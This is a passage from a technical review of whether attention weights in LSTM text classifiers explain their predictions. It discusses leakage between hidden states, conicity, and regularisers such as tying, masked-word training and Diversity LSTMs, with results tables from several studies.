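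Leakage also seems to depend on the model's confidence. When the base model was unsure of a sentence, its word-level probabilities looked much like those of the regularised models, and Tutek believes that leakage happens only when the model is confident. He bases this on individual plotted examples, but it would make sense, since a network has no strong signal to spread in a sentence it cannot classify.

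Tutek found that plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, resist attention edits less than LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). He attributes this to slower overfitting. Another possible explanation is that plain networks cannot carry a signal as far, since he notes elsewhere that they lose information after a certain number of words.

Attention to punctuation is a more indirect sign of leakage. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation marks received 28.6% of the attention in Yelp reviews and 34.0% in Amazon reviews, although they made up only about 11% of the tokens. A full stop carries very little information about whether a review is positive. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at the full stop summarises the text around it, which would explain the attention. Attention could also settle on arbitrary positions once most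 hidden states contain the same information, which would imply leakage too.

Tutek and Šnajder tested how closely a hidden state is linked to its own word by estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and the hidden states into another 1,000, and calculated how well one cluster label predicts the other. For the most frequent words, the base models scored between 1.6 and 3.7. Adding each embedding to its hidden state, which they treat as close to the best achievable result, gave between 4.3 and 5.5. The base encoder therefore loses much of the word's identity. This supports blockage, but the score does not measure whether the hidden states indicate the same class.

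*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) likewise found only a weak relationship between inputs and the hidden states at the same positions, on three text classification tasks. The result held for both ordinary attention and sparse attention, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero.

Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input word while the attention weights stay fixed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB, τ averaged 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word separately. On 20 Newsgroups the figures were about 0.1 and 0.65. The lower LSTM figures are consistent with leakage, since changing one word also changes the hidden states of others.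 Mohankumar and colleagues object that τ gives too much influence to the many words with tiny weights, whose order is mostly noise. With Pearson correlation, which depends more on the large weights, their ordinary LSTM reached 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. The most heavily weighted hidden states therefore seem to keep a fairly strong link to their own words, so leakage seems far from total.

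### Tasks with a second text

Resistance to attention edits largely disappears in tasks where the right output depends on a second text. When Vashishth and colleagues permuted the attention weights of trained models, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points on four single-text datasets. On SNLI, which pairs sentences, it fell by 41.0 points, from 75.7%. In a smaller check on 100 texts per condition, permutation reduced the share of correct predictions from 91% to 84% on IMDB and from 98% to 24% on bAbI questions.

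One proposed explanation is that attention works as a gate when its scores do not depend on a second text. This describes the formula correctly but does not explain why the classifiers resist attention edits. A gate can be essential to a network, and the Diabetes models are extremely fragile even though they use the same single-text formula.

A simpler explanation is the architecture of the paired models. In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of hidden states from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only by changing the attention weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and accuracy falls to 32.8%, about the rate expected from guessing among three equally common classes. Models trained with uniform weights from the start reached at most 33.9%, so the other parameters could not adapt in this case.

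If an encoder reads a story before it has any information about the question, it cannot spread the answer across the hidden states, because different questions have different answers. To answer correctly, the model therefore needs hidden states that differ from one another and attention that picks out the right one.

Translation is similar, since each output word depends on different parts of the source sentence. Vashishth and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. On one English–German dataset, imposing uniform attention weights after training reduced BLEU from 31.3 to 1.9. A model trained with uniform weights from the start scored 20.9.

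Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, edited the attention weights for one output word at a time in a recurrent German–English system and checked whether it still produced the same word. With uniform weights, the system kept 53% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 11% of content words. For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, at least one of three edits (uniform weights, permutation, or removing the largest weight) left the output unchanged. Moradi and colleagues attribute the gap to the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation. They argue that function words depend more on the decoder's own record of the words produced so far than on the source. The end-of-sentence marker stayed the same in 94% of cases.

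Another test replaced the weighted average with the encoder's last hidden state alone. This preserved only 2% of content words, so the last state was a poor summary of the source sentence. The encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, as in the classifiers, so heavy leakage is not inevitable in LSTMs. Leakage seems to develop when one label describes the whole text and the task gives the network no reason to keep the positions distinct.

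### Conicity

Mohankumar and colleagues propose a geometric explanation: the hidden states of an LSTM all point in similar directions, so any weighted average of them is much the same. They measure this with conicity, the average cosine between the hidden states of a text and their mean:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

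It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. When the directions are random and the space has many dimensions, its expected value is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a text of $T$ words, or about 0.23 for 19 words and 0.02 for 2,000. The value is higher in short texts because each vector makes up more of the mean that it is compared with.

Average conicity in trained LSTMs ranged from 0.43 on the third bAbI task to 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and the drug-reaction tweets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions.

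| Dataset | Trained LSTM | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Anaemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The hidden states clearly partly share a direction, but the cone they form around their mean is not very narrow. A cosine of 0.77 is an angle of about 40 degrees from the mean, and 0.46 is about 63 degrees, so word-level scores can still differ considerably.

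The larger problem is that conicity takes every direction into account, while the classifier uses only one. Each hidden state is the mean plus a remainder, $h_t = \bar h + r_t$, so its word-level score is

$$s_t = (w^\top \bar h + b_0) + w^\top r_t .$$

The bracketed term is the same for every word in the text, so editing the attention cannot change it. An edit can move the logit only through differences between words in $w^\top r_t$, which measure their spread along the classifier's direction.

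Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions and the classifier has weights $w = (1, 0)$ and no bias. The states $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$ are nearly parallel, with a conicity of 0.995, but they score +1 and −1, so moving attention from one to the other flips the prediction. The states $(2, 5)$ and $(2, -5)$ point in very different directions, with a conicity of 0.37, but both score 2, so moving attention between them does not change the output. Adding a large shared vector at right angles to $w$ to all the states would bring conicity arbitrarily close to 1 without changing any prediction.

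Comparisons between datasets are consistent with this. Diabetes has a conicity of 0.61, yet it was the most fragile dataset in Tutek and Šnajder's tests. 20 Newsgroups has one of the highest conicities, but their dot-product model lost 35.2 points of F1 on it under uniform weights. SNLI and Yelp have almost the same conicity, but in Vashishth and colleagues' tests permutation lowered accuracy by 41.0 points on SNLI and 7.8 on Yelp. The comparison is only approximate because each group trained its own models, and Vashishth and colleagues used a five-class version of Yelp while Mohankumar and colleagues used two classes.

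Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity only one potential reason for the resistance. It may often accompany the real cause, a narrow range of word-level scores. Leakage gives hidden states a shared component, and when that component points along $w$, conicity rises and the scores converge. Training that lowers conicity makes predictions more sensitive to permutation, but it may also widen the spread of hidden states along $w$. Reporting the range of word-level scores in each text, $s_{\max} - s_{\min}$, together with the logit would separate the two explanations and requires only the hidden states and the classifier's weights.

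## Regularisers that tie hidden states to their words

If leakage between hidden states protects ordinary recurrent classifiers, then a model's predictions should be easier to flip when its hidden states stay close to their own words. Tutek and Šnajder tested this with four methods. Two feed each word's embedding directly into its hidden state, which changed little on most datasets. The other two, tying and masked-word training, add a term to the training loss. These usually made predictions much easier to flip, though masked-word training did so less reliably than tying.

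### The four methods

Write $g_t$ for the LSTM's output at word $t$ and $e_t$ for the word's embedding. In the base model, $h_t = g_t$. Concatenation places the two vectors end to end, and a residual connection adds them:

$$h_t^{\text{cat}} = [\,g_t\,;\,e_t\,], \qquad h_t^{\text{res}} = g_t + e_t$$

With concatenation, the classifier has separate weights for the two halves, so the word-level score has two parts:

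$$s_t = w_1^\top g_t + w_2^\top e_t + b_0$$

The part with $e_t$ depends only on the word. The part with $g_t$ can still contain whatever the LSTM carried over from other words, and the loss does not prevent it from dominating. A residual connection gives the same formula with $w_1 = w_2$. The classifier then cannot ignore the embedding, but the LSTM can still add the same strong signal at every position. Neither method penalises leakage, and Tutek and Šnajder use both as baselines.

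Tying penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

The hidden state and the word embedding must have the same length, so Tutek and Šnajder gave each of the two LSTMs 150 outputs, 300 in total. Earlier studies had used 128. Tutek lists the embeddings as frozen during training. If they were not frozen, training could reduce the penalty by moving the embeddings towards the hidden states.

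A small distance limits how far context can change a word-level score:

$$\left|\,s_t - (w^\top e_t + b_0)\,\right| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert$$

The expression in brackets is the score the word would have if the classifier read its embedding directly, so it is the same in every text. As $h_t$ approaches $e_t$, a neutral word such as "the" can no longer score strongly positive in good reviews and strongly negative in bad ones.

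The inequality also means that changing a word's score by $a$ requires moving its hidden state by at least $a/\lVert w\rVert$. In the earlier ten-word example, leakage raised nine scores by 2.5 and the probability of the correct class from 0.70 to 0.93, which lowers the task loss by 0.28. Suppose that the word-level scores without leakage are those of the embeddings and that $\delta = 20$. With $\lVert w\rVert = 5$, the same leakage adds at least 4.5 to the penalty, so the total loss rises. With $\lVert w\rVert = 50$, the minimum increase in the penalty is only 0.045, so the total loss can fall. Tying therefore discourages leakage but does not rule it out, since a model could keep a small shared signal in its hidden states and amplify it with large classifier weights.

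Masked-word training works less directly. The encoder reads a second copy of the text in which 15% of the words, chosen at random, are mostly hidden behind a mask symbol, and it has to predict the originals. If $\hat h_t$ is the hidden state at a chosen position, the predicted probability of vocabulary word $v$ is

$$P(v \mid \hat h_t) = \frac{e^{\,e_v^\top \hat h_t}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\,e_{v'}^\top \hat h_t}}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \eta\, L_{\text{MLM}}$$

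and $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for these predictions. The output layer reuses the frozen embeddings $e_v$, so the hidden state has to line up with the embedding of the missing word. With a trainable output layer, the model could instead have learned a new code for words and left its hidden states unlike the embeddings.

The idea came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same transformer, a network in which words exchange information through several layers of attention, on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction. When it was trained on masked-word prediction, information about a word's identity faded in the lower layers and returned in the top two. A single-layer LSTM has no upper layers where that information could return, so it was unclear whether it would benefit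 too.

The masked-word loss affects the classifier only through the encoder that both tasks share. It does not compare a hidden state in the classified text with its own word. The encoder has to recover each masked word from its neighbours, so the loss rewards moving information between positions. But it also discourages making all positions alike, because the hidden state that predicts "film" must differ from the one that predicts "terrible".

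The number of masked-word predictions grows with text length. Masking 15% of the words gives two or three predictions for an average SST sentence and about 289 for an average anaemia note. Tutek and Šnajder adjusted $\eta$ between 0.1 and 5 to keep these predictions from dominating training on long texts.

### Effects on F1

Tutek and Šnajder trained single-layer bidirectional LSTMs with additive and dot-product attention on six datasets, then replaced the attention weights with uniform or permuted ones. They averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the F1 points lost with uniform weights before the slash and with permuted weights after it. It omits the diabetes notes, where every edit reduced F1 to zero.

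| Dataset | Attention | Base | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | additive | 2.8 / 5.0 | 1.9 / 4.7 | 7.0 / 18.0 | 5.9 / 15.6 |
| SST | dot-product | 2.6 / 6.5 | 3.4 / 7.4 | 9.9 / 20.0 | 3.0 / 5.4 |
| AG News | additive | 2.3 / 3.9 | 1.5 / 2.6 | 3.3 / 14.6 | 1.5 / 6.6 |
| AG News | dot-product | 2.3 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 12.2 | 2.0 / 5.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | additive | 9.8 / 14.1 | 25.0 / 28.2 | 39.7 / 43.2 | 76.3 / 66.0 |
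| 20 Newsgroups | dot-product | 35.2 / 36.8 | 40.4 / 37.1 | 37.0 / 42.8 | 79.6 / 72.8 |
| IMDB | additive | 10.0 / 13.4 | 10.2 / 14.0 | 56.2 / 43.3 | 22.8 / 26.5 |
| IMDB | dot-product | 18.6 / 22.9 | 17.2 / 20.8 | 57.7 / 45.3 | 15.3 / 18.5 |
| Anaemia | additive | 21.6 / 22.4 | 19.3 / 22.2 | 31.4 / 27.6 | 35.0 / 37.7 |
| Anaemia | dot-product | 10.2 / 14.4 | 15.2 / 17.2 | 91.0 / 59.7 | 37.8 / 33.9 |
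| Average | | 11.5 / 14.3 | 13.6 / 15.7 | 33.6 / 32.7 | 27.9 / 28.8 |

Tying increased the loss in all 20 comparisons with the base model and more than doubled it on average. The increases were largest on IMDB and on the anaemia notes with dot-product attention, where uniform weights reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to zero.

F1 is never negative, so an average of zero means that all five runs scored zero and no model correctly identified a case of chronic anaemia. If chance during training decided which class the neutral words favour, the probability of all five runs leaning towards acute anaemia would be only about 1 in 32. The shared offset discussed earlier therefore probably comes from the dataset.

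The IMDB result also looks like a shift towards one class. With uniform weights, the tied additive model had an F1 of 30.9. If its precision was between 50% and 100%, its recall was only about 18% to 22%, so it labelled roughly four out of five positive reviews negative. This assumes that the five runs behaved alike, which the published averages do not show.

Permuted weights did more damage than uniform ones in every base model. In the tied models, they did two to four times as much damage as uniform weights on SST and AG News, but less on IMDB and the anaemia notes. The weighted-average identity explains both patterns, since permutation scatters each logit around its value under uniform weights. This scatter makes some correct predictions wrong when most of those values are on the correct side of the decision boundary, and corrects some wrong predictions when many are on the wrong side.

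Tutek and Šnajder report results only for the best-performing value of $\delta$ and do not say whether "best" refers to F1 before the edits or to the size of the drop after them. Choosing by the drop would exaggerate the effect, but is unlikely to explain increases as large as those on IMDB.

### The cost in ordinary performance

Tying lowered F1 by an average of 0.8 points with the learned attention weights in place. The largest drop was 1.7 points, on the anaemia notes with dot-product attention. Masked-word training lowered F1 by 1.2 points on average and 2.7 at most. Both methods scored slightly higher than the base model on 20 Newsgroups with additive attention.

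Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, found similar drops in performance from tying. F1 fell by three points on IMDB and on a dataset of subjective and objective film snippets, and did not change on SST or on a set of questions sorted by type. These results partly depend on how they chose the penalty, since they used the strongest one that kept validation F1 within three points of the base model.

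Tying lowers performance only slightly on these datasets because they require little context. A tied model comes close to scoring each word separately, so it may handle phrases like "not good" poorly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compared several encoders on four of the same datasets. With additive attention, an encoder that processes each word separately scored 0.76 on SST, 0.88 on IMDB, 0.92 on AG News and 0.87 on the anaemia notes, while the LSTM scored 0.75, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.89. Tying would probably lower performance more on a task that depends heavily on word order.

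### Where the methods fail

The model with concatenation was more fragile than the base model in 10 of the 20 comparisons and less fragile in the other 10, as expected if concatenation had no effect. The one large change was on 20 Newsgroups with additive attention, where the loss under uniform weights rose from 9.8 to 25.0 points. Tutek and Šnajder omit the F1 results for residual connections to save space, but report that they were consistently comparable to those for concatenation.

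Masked-word training increased fragility in 15 comparisons and produced the largest losses of any method on 20 Newsgroups, up to 79.6 points. But on IMDB with dot-product attention, it made the model less fragile than the base model under both edits. The model lost 15.3 points with uniform weights, compared with 18.6 for the base model, and 18.5 points with permuted weights, compared with 22.9. Masked-word training also slightly reduced the loss under uniform weights on AG News.

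The amount of training data might explain why the effect is so strong on 20 Newsgroups, which has 1,233 training posts against IMDB's 17,212 reviews. A network can quickly fit the labels of a small dataset, after which the masked-word loss would supply most of the remaining training signal. Nobody seems to have tested this. Text length is a less likely explanation because it differs much less, with posts averaging 164 words and reviews 234.

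Tying had a weak result on 20 Newsgroups. With dot-product attention, the tied model lost 37.0 points under uniform weights, barely more than the base model's 35.2. The test set contains only 382 posts, so the difference amounts to roughly seven posts, and the published table does not show how much the five runs varied. The base model was already very fragile, but a larger loss was possible, since the model lost 79.6 points after masked-word training.

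### What the methods do to the hidden states

To check the mechanism, Tutek and Šnajder compared the regularised models with the base model on the average word-level probability of the correct class in correctly classified texts, and on the mutual information between hidden states and words. The table gives the probability first, then the mutual information for the most frequent words, both for additive attention.

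| Dataset | Base | Residual | Tying | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71, 2.3 | 0.69, 5.1 | 0.59, 4.9 | 0.63, 3.7 |
| AG News | 0.89, 1.9 | 0.82, 5.5 | 0.62, 4.1 | 0.70, 3.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.81, 1.6 | 0.55, 4.3 | 0.58, 4.0 | 0.51, 3.7 |
| IMDB | 0.63, 2.5 | 0.61, 5.0 | 0.53, 5.2 | 0.56, 3.7 |
| Anaemia | 0.57, 3.7 | 0.55, 5.3 | 0.53, 4.2 | 0.52, 4.0 |

Tying brought the average word closer to the decision boundary on every dataset, as expected under the leakage account. The largest change was on AG News, where the average word's probability for the correct class fell from 0.887 to 0.615. A probability of 0.615 corresponds to a logit of about 0.5, so the average word still favours the correct class. Giving every word the same weight therefore makes the tied model much less confident but flips few of its predictions, and performance drops by only 3.3 points, compared with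 2.3 for the base model. Permuting the weights scatters the logits around this smaller value and lowers performance by 14.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the base model.

A model with a lower average is not always more fragile. On IMDB with dot-product attention, masked-word training reduced the average from 0.590 to 0.553, but the model's predictions became slightly harder to flip. On 20 Newsgroups, also with dot-product attention, tying reduced the average from 0.687 to 0.516 but hardly changed the loss under uniform weights.

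The average can mislead because it combines the two classes. Suppose the typical word gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 in negative notes and 0.48 in positive ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.515, but a model with uniform weights would label nearly every note negative. If the probability were 0.515 in both classes, uniform weights might flip far fewer predictions. Two of the models had an average of 0.515 on the anaemia notes, but under uniform weights the tied dot-product model lost 91.0 points and the masked-word model with additive attention lost 35.0. Separate averages for each class would show whether a shift towards one class explains the difference.

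Mutual information rose under all three methods. On SST, tying raised it from 2.32 in the base model to 4.87. Residual connections raised it more than tying did on four of the five datasets, but Tutek and Šnajder report that these connections affected F1 about as little as concatenation did. Tying limits both blockage and leakage, while a residual connection removes only the blockage. This again suggests that leakage is the main source of resistance.

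The mutual information figures are rough. Tutek and Šnajder adapted the clustering method from Voita and colleagues, who warn that mutual information between high-dimensional vectors is hard to estimate from finite samples and used another technique for the rest of their analysis. The SST training set has only about 117,000 words, while 1,000 embedding clusters and 1,000 hidden-state clusters can form a million pairs. Such sparse data tends to inflate the estimate. The inflation should be similar for all methods on the same dataset, so the large gap between the base and tied models is probably real.

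Plots of individual SST sentences agree with the averages. In the tied model, neutral words stay near a probability of 0.5, and words that express an opinion stand out. For one sentence, every model predicted a negative review only because of the word "difficult". Tutek and Šnajder suggest that a single-layer LSTM may be unable to handle even simple nuances, with or without a regulariser. They also show a rare case where the regularised models were more confident in the correct answer than the base model.

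### Deeper encoders

The results above are for one LSTM layer. Tutek and Šnajder also ran a preliminary experiment with two and three layers, where each added layer takes the hidden states of the layer below as input. The table shows the F1 points lost under uniform weights with one, two and three layers.

| Dataset | Base | Tying | Masked-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.8, 1.0, 0.7 | 7.0, 3.7, 2.7 | 5.9, 3.8, 7.3 |
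| AG News | 2.3, 0.3, 0.0 | 3.3, 3.7, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.6, 13.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8, 0.9, 0.0 | 39.7, 17.5, 30.3 | 76.3, 31.6, 17.9 |
| IMDB | 10.0, 3.1, 1.2 | 56.2, 51.2, 7.6 | 22.8, 14.5, 87.1 |

The base model became more resistant to changes in its attention weights with every added layer, and with three layers it was almost immune. This fits the leakage account, because each added layer lets the network mix more information between words.

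The drop in the regularised models' F1 varied erratically with the number of layers. On IMDB, the tied model still lost 51.2 points with two layers but only 7.6 with three. The masked-word model lost 14.5 points with two layers and 87.1 with three, which reduced its F1 to zero. On AG News, permuting the weights lowered the masked-word model's F1 by 3.8 points with two layers and 62.5 with three.

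Tutek and Šnajder chose the regularisation weights for single-layer networks and did not retune them, so poorly chosen weights may explain some of this variation. Tying also compares only the top layer with the embeddings and leaves the layers between them unconstrained. Tutek and Šnajder call the results "far from conclusive" and recommend a more careful study.

The three-layer base model on 20 Newsgroups lost 0.0 points with both uniform and permuted attention weights. Its hidden states may all have supported the same prediction, or its attention may already have been uniform, in which case neither edit changed the weights. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

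Tutek and Šnajder encountered uniform attention in their first dot-product models and fixed it by changing the starting values of the query vector. By default, PyTorch, their software library, draws each entry of this vector from a range of about −0.058 to 0.058 for a hidden state of 300 numbers. They replaced this with a standard normal distribution, whose typical values are about 30 times larger. If the entries of the hidden states have a typical size of 0.3, the initial attention scores vary by about 0.01 with the default and about 0.3 with the new values. After the softmax, the attention weights typically differ by about 1% and 35%, respectively.

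A small start does not by itself explain why training never moved the weights apart. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = (p-y)\,\alpha_t\,(s_t - z).$$

The gradient that trains attention vanishes when every word-level score equals the logit of the whole text. If leakage makes the scores similar before attention has become selective, attention receives little training signal. But the regularised dot-product models had the same problem, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone repeating these experiments should check how far the learned weights are from uniform before interpreting a small drop in F1 as resistance to changes in those weights.

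### Other recurrent networks

*Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) extended the study to a wider range of recurrent networks. Tutek describes experiments with plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with one to three layers, on the five datasets in the tables above. He also tried tying with the sum of absolute differences (the L1 norm) instead of squared differences, and with a mixture of the two. The L1 norm penalises a few large deviations less heavily than squared differences do, so in principle a hidden state could copy most of its embedding and use the remaining entries for context.

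Averaged over datasets and models, F1 after the edits was 0.14 lower with tying (14 points on a 100-point scale), and the Brier score was 0.07 higher. The Brier score would rise by that much if the probability of the correct class fell from 0.95 to 0.73 on every text. The article attributes these averages to tying, while Tutek's thesis gives the same numbers for regularisation in general.

The new average of 14 points is lower than the 2020 results would suggest. In those experiments, the edited tied models scored about 19 to 23 points lower than the edited base models. If the new average makes the same comparison, it could be smaller because it includes deeper networks, in which tying often had less effect.

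In the extended experiments, masked-word training was again the less dependable of the two regularisers. Tutek found that it reduced fragility somewhat less than tying did, and that its effect on mutual information was inconsistent and varied a lot between runs. Tying raised mutual information consistently, with very little variation. Jukić and colleagues chose tying for their experiments because it had been more efficient and stable than masked-word training. The best regularisation weight depends on the data, and Tutek needed smaller weights for datasets with longer texts.

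### How large the edits are

Uniform and permuted weights are both drastic edits. Suppose five words hold 80% of the attention in a 234-word review. Uniform weights leave those words with 2%, so the edit moves 0.78 of the attention mass. If half the words hold 70% of the attention, with equal weights within each half, the same edit moves only 0.20.

When the average word is close to the decision boundary, a model can make a confident prediction only by concentrating its attention on the few words far from that boundary. A tied model's attention is therefore probably more selective than a base model's, and Tutek found that regularised models put more attention on words that express sentiment. Replacing selective attention with uniform weights moves more attention mass, so part of the tied model's extra loss in F1 may come from this larger change rather than from greater sensitivity to each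 unit moved. Reporting the mass moved alongside the drop in F1 would help separate the two.

The smallest edit that flips a prediction would be a more direct measure of fragility, and it could reverse how two models rank. Suppose a text has ten words with equal attention, nine scoring +1 and one scoring −3. The logit is 0.6. Uniform and permuted weights change nothing, so the prediction looks completely resistant. But shifting 0.15 of the attention onto the negative word brings the logit to zero, and any further shift flips the prediction. In the earlier example with 0.8 of the attention on one strong word, uniform weights do flip the prediction, but the smallest edit that flips it has to move about 0.69 of the attention.

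No study of tied models appears to have measured the smallest change in attention weights that flips a prediction. Serrano and Smith tested models without tying. They zeroed the largest weight in one test and removed hidden states in ranked order until the decision flipped in another, but the share of states removed does not show how much attention had to move. Chrysostomou and Aletras recorded what fraction of a text's words they had to remove before the decision changed. In models without their modification, removing only the most heavily attended word flipped an average of 8.4% of decisions with additive attention and 5.4% with dot-product attention. But they deleted the words from the input, which changes the other hidden states as well as the attention.

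*CAR-MIL* (2026) comes closer to the idea. It studies models that assign one label to a whole bag of items, and it builds on a definition of a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that shifts a prediction to a chosen output. It applies this definition to the attention over the items to regularise training, not to measure tied text classifiers.

For the classifiers in this section, the word-level scores are enough to calculate the smallest change in attention that flips the prediction for each text. The calculation is exact and shifts attention from the highest-scoring words to the lowest, as described earlier. The distribution of this minimum over a test set would show how many predictions a small edit can flip and allow a fair comparison between models whose attention is concentrated to different degrees.

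## Regularisers that spread hidden states apart or reward sensitivity

Tying makes predictions easier to flip by keeping each hidden state close to its own word. Mohankumar and colleagues built two models on a looser requirement, that the hidden states of a text should point in different directions, whatever they represent. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, rewarded the model for changing its output when its attention changes, and placed no condition on the hidden states.

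### The Orthogonal and Diversity LSTMs

The Orthogonal LSTM changes the encoder and adds nothing to the loss. It computes the usual LSTM output $g_t$, then subtracts the part of it that lies along the sum of the earlier hidden states:

$$M_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = g_t - \frac{g_t^\top M_t}{M_t^\top M_t}\, M_t$$

The sum of the earlier hidden states points in the same direction as their mean, so each hidden state is at right angles to that mean, though not necessarily to each earlier state. The subtraction does not change the LSTM's memory, so information can still pass from earlier words to later ones.

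This constraint limits how far uniform weights can move the logit from the bias. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the sum of the hidden states equals the sum of their squared lengths. If each of the $T$ states has length $r$, their mean has length $r/\sqrt{T}$, which is about $r/15$ for a 234-word review. The logit under uniform weights is then within about $\lVert w\rVert r/15$ of the bias, while attention on a single word could move it up to $\lVert w\rVert r$ away. The model could compensate with larger classifier weights, but they would have to grow with the length of the text.

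The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder and adds conicity, the average cosine between the hidden states and their mean, to the loss:

$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

The published formula omits the logarithm, but the text describes maximising the log-likelihood. In tasks with two texts, $H$ contains only the hidden states that receive attention. The factor $\lambda$ was 0.1 on SNLI, 0.2 on CNN and 0.5 on the other datasets.

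On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this reduces the loss by 0.31, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.74 to 1. When all hidden states have the same length, conicity equals the length of their mean divided by the length of one state, so the mean shrinks from 69% to 8% of that length. Attention edits cannot change the part of the logit that comes from the mean, so shrinking the mean could make the weights matter more.

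The table shows accuracy followed by conicity for most of the datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8, 0.68 | 80.0, 0.20 | 80.1, 0.28 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5, 0.69 | 88.5, 0.08 | 88.7, 0.18 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 95.6, 0.53 | 95.4, 0.06 | 96.0, 0.18 | 92.9 |
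| Amazon | 93.7, 0.50 | 92.9, 0.05 | 93.0, 0.16 | 87.9 |
| Anaemia | 88.5, 0.46 | 90.1, 0.09 | 90.2, 0.12 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3, 0.61 | 92.0, 0.08 | 87.1, 0.12 | 85.4 |
| ADR Tweets | 87.0, 0.77 | 87.0, 0.24 | 83.2, 0.27 | 80.6 |
| SNLI | 78.2, 0.56 | 77.0, 0.12 | 76.5, 0.27 | 75.4 |
| Quora question pairs | 78.7, 0.59 | 78.4, 0.04 | 78.6, 0.33 | 77.8 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.1, 0.56 | 100.0, 0.07 | 99.9, 0.22 | 42.0 |
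| bAbI 2 | 40.1, 0.48 | 40.2, 0.05 | 56.1, 0.21 | 33.2 |
| bAbI 3 | 47.7, 0.43 | 50.9, 0.10 | 51.2, 0.12 | 31.6 |
| CNN | 63.1, 0.45 | 58.2, 0.06 | 54.3, 0.07 | 37.4 |

The Diversity LSTM lost 4.9 points of accuracy on CNN, about 2.5 on 20 Newsgroups and less than 2 on every other dataset. The Orthogonal LSTM's results varied more across datasets, with losses of 8.8 points on CNN and 5.3 on Diabetes but a gain of 16 on the second bAbI task. Mohankumar and colleagues report one accuracy per model and no measure of variation between runs, so some of that gain could be due to chance.

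On SST, neither new model beat the one that processes each word separately, so they may have gained nothing from context there. Both beat it by about five points on Amazon reviews and by almost 58 on the first bAbI task, so they clearly still use context on those datasets. The penalty allows this because a hidden state can contain as much information from other words as the task needs, provided that the states do not all point the same way.

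### Sensitivity to permutation and erasure

Permuting the attention weights changed the outputs of both new models substantially, while the ordinary LSTM's output changed little on several datasets. Mohankumar and colleagues also removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the most heavily attended, until the decision flipped. The ordinary LSTM often kept its decision until a large share of the states had been removed, while the new models flipped much sooner. The paper shows both results only as plots, so it is hard to compare the size of the effect with that of tying.

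Question answering was an exception because the ordinary LSTM's predictions already flipped early. The answer in these datasets is a word or phrase from the passage, and the model attended to it, so removing the hidden states for those words removed the answer. This fits the earlier point that an encoder cannot spread an answer across the passage before it has any information about the question.

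Paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, was an exception in the other direction because flips came late. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that this task requires the whole sentence. But the Diversity LSTM's conicity on this dataset was 0.04, its lowest on any dataset and far below the 0.30 expected from random directions, so widely spread hidden states are evidently not enough to produce early flips. A late flip means that the remaining states still average out to the same decision after the most attended ones are removed.

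Some of the extra sensitivity to permutation may come from more selective attention, because shuffling moves more of the attention when the weights are uneven. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to pick a short set of words from which each model could still classify the text. On SST, this set made up 24% of the words and received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM, compared with 17.5% of the words and 62% of the attention in the Diversity LSTM. On Amazon reviews, the attention per word in the set was lower in the Diversity LSTM, because the set's share of attention rose from 35% to 40% while its share of the words rose from 16% to 24%.

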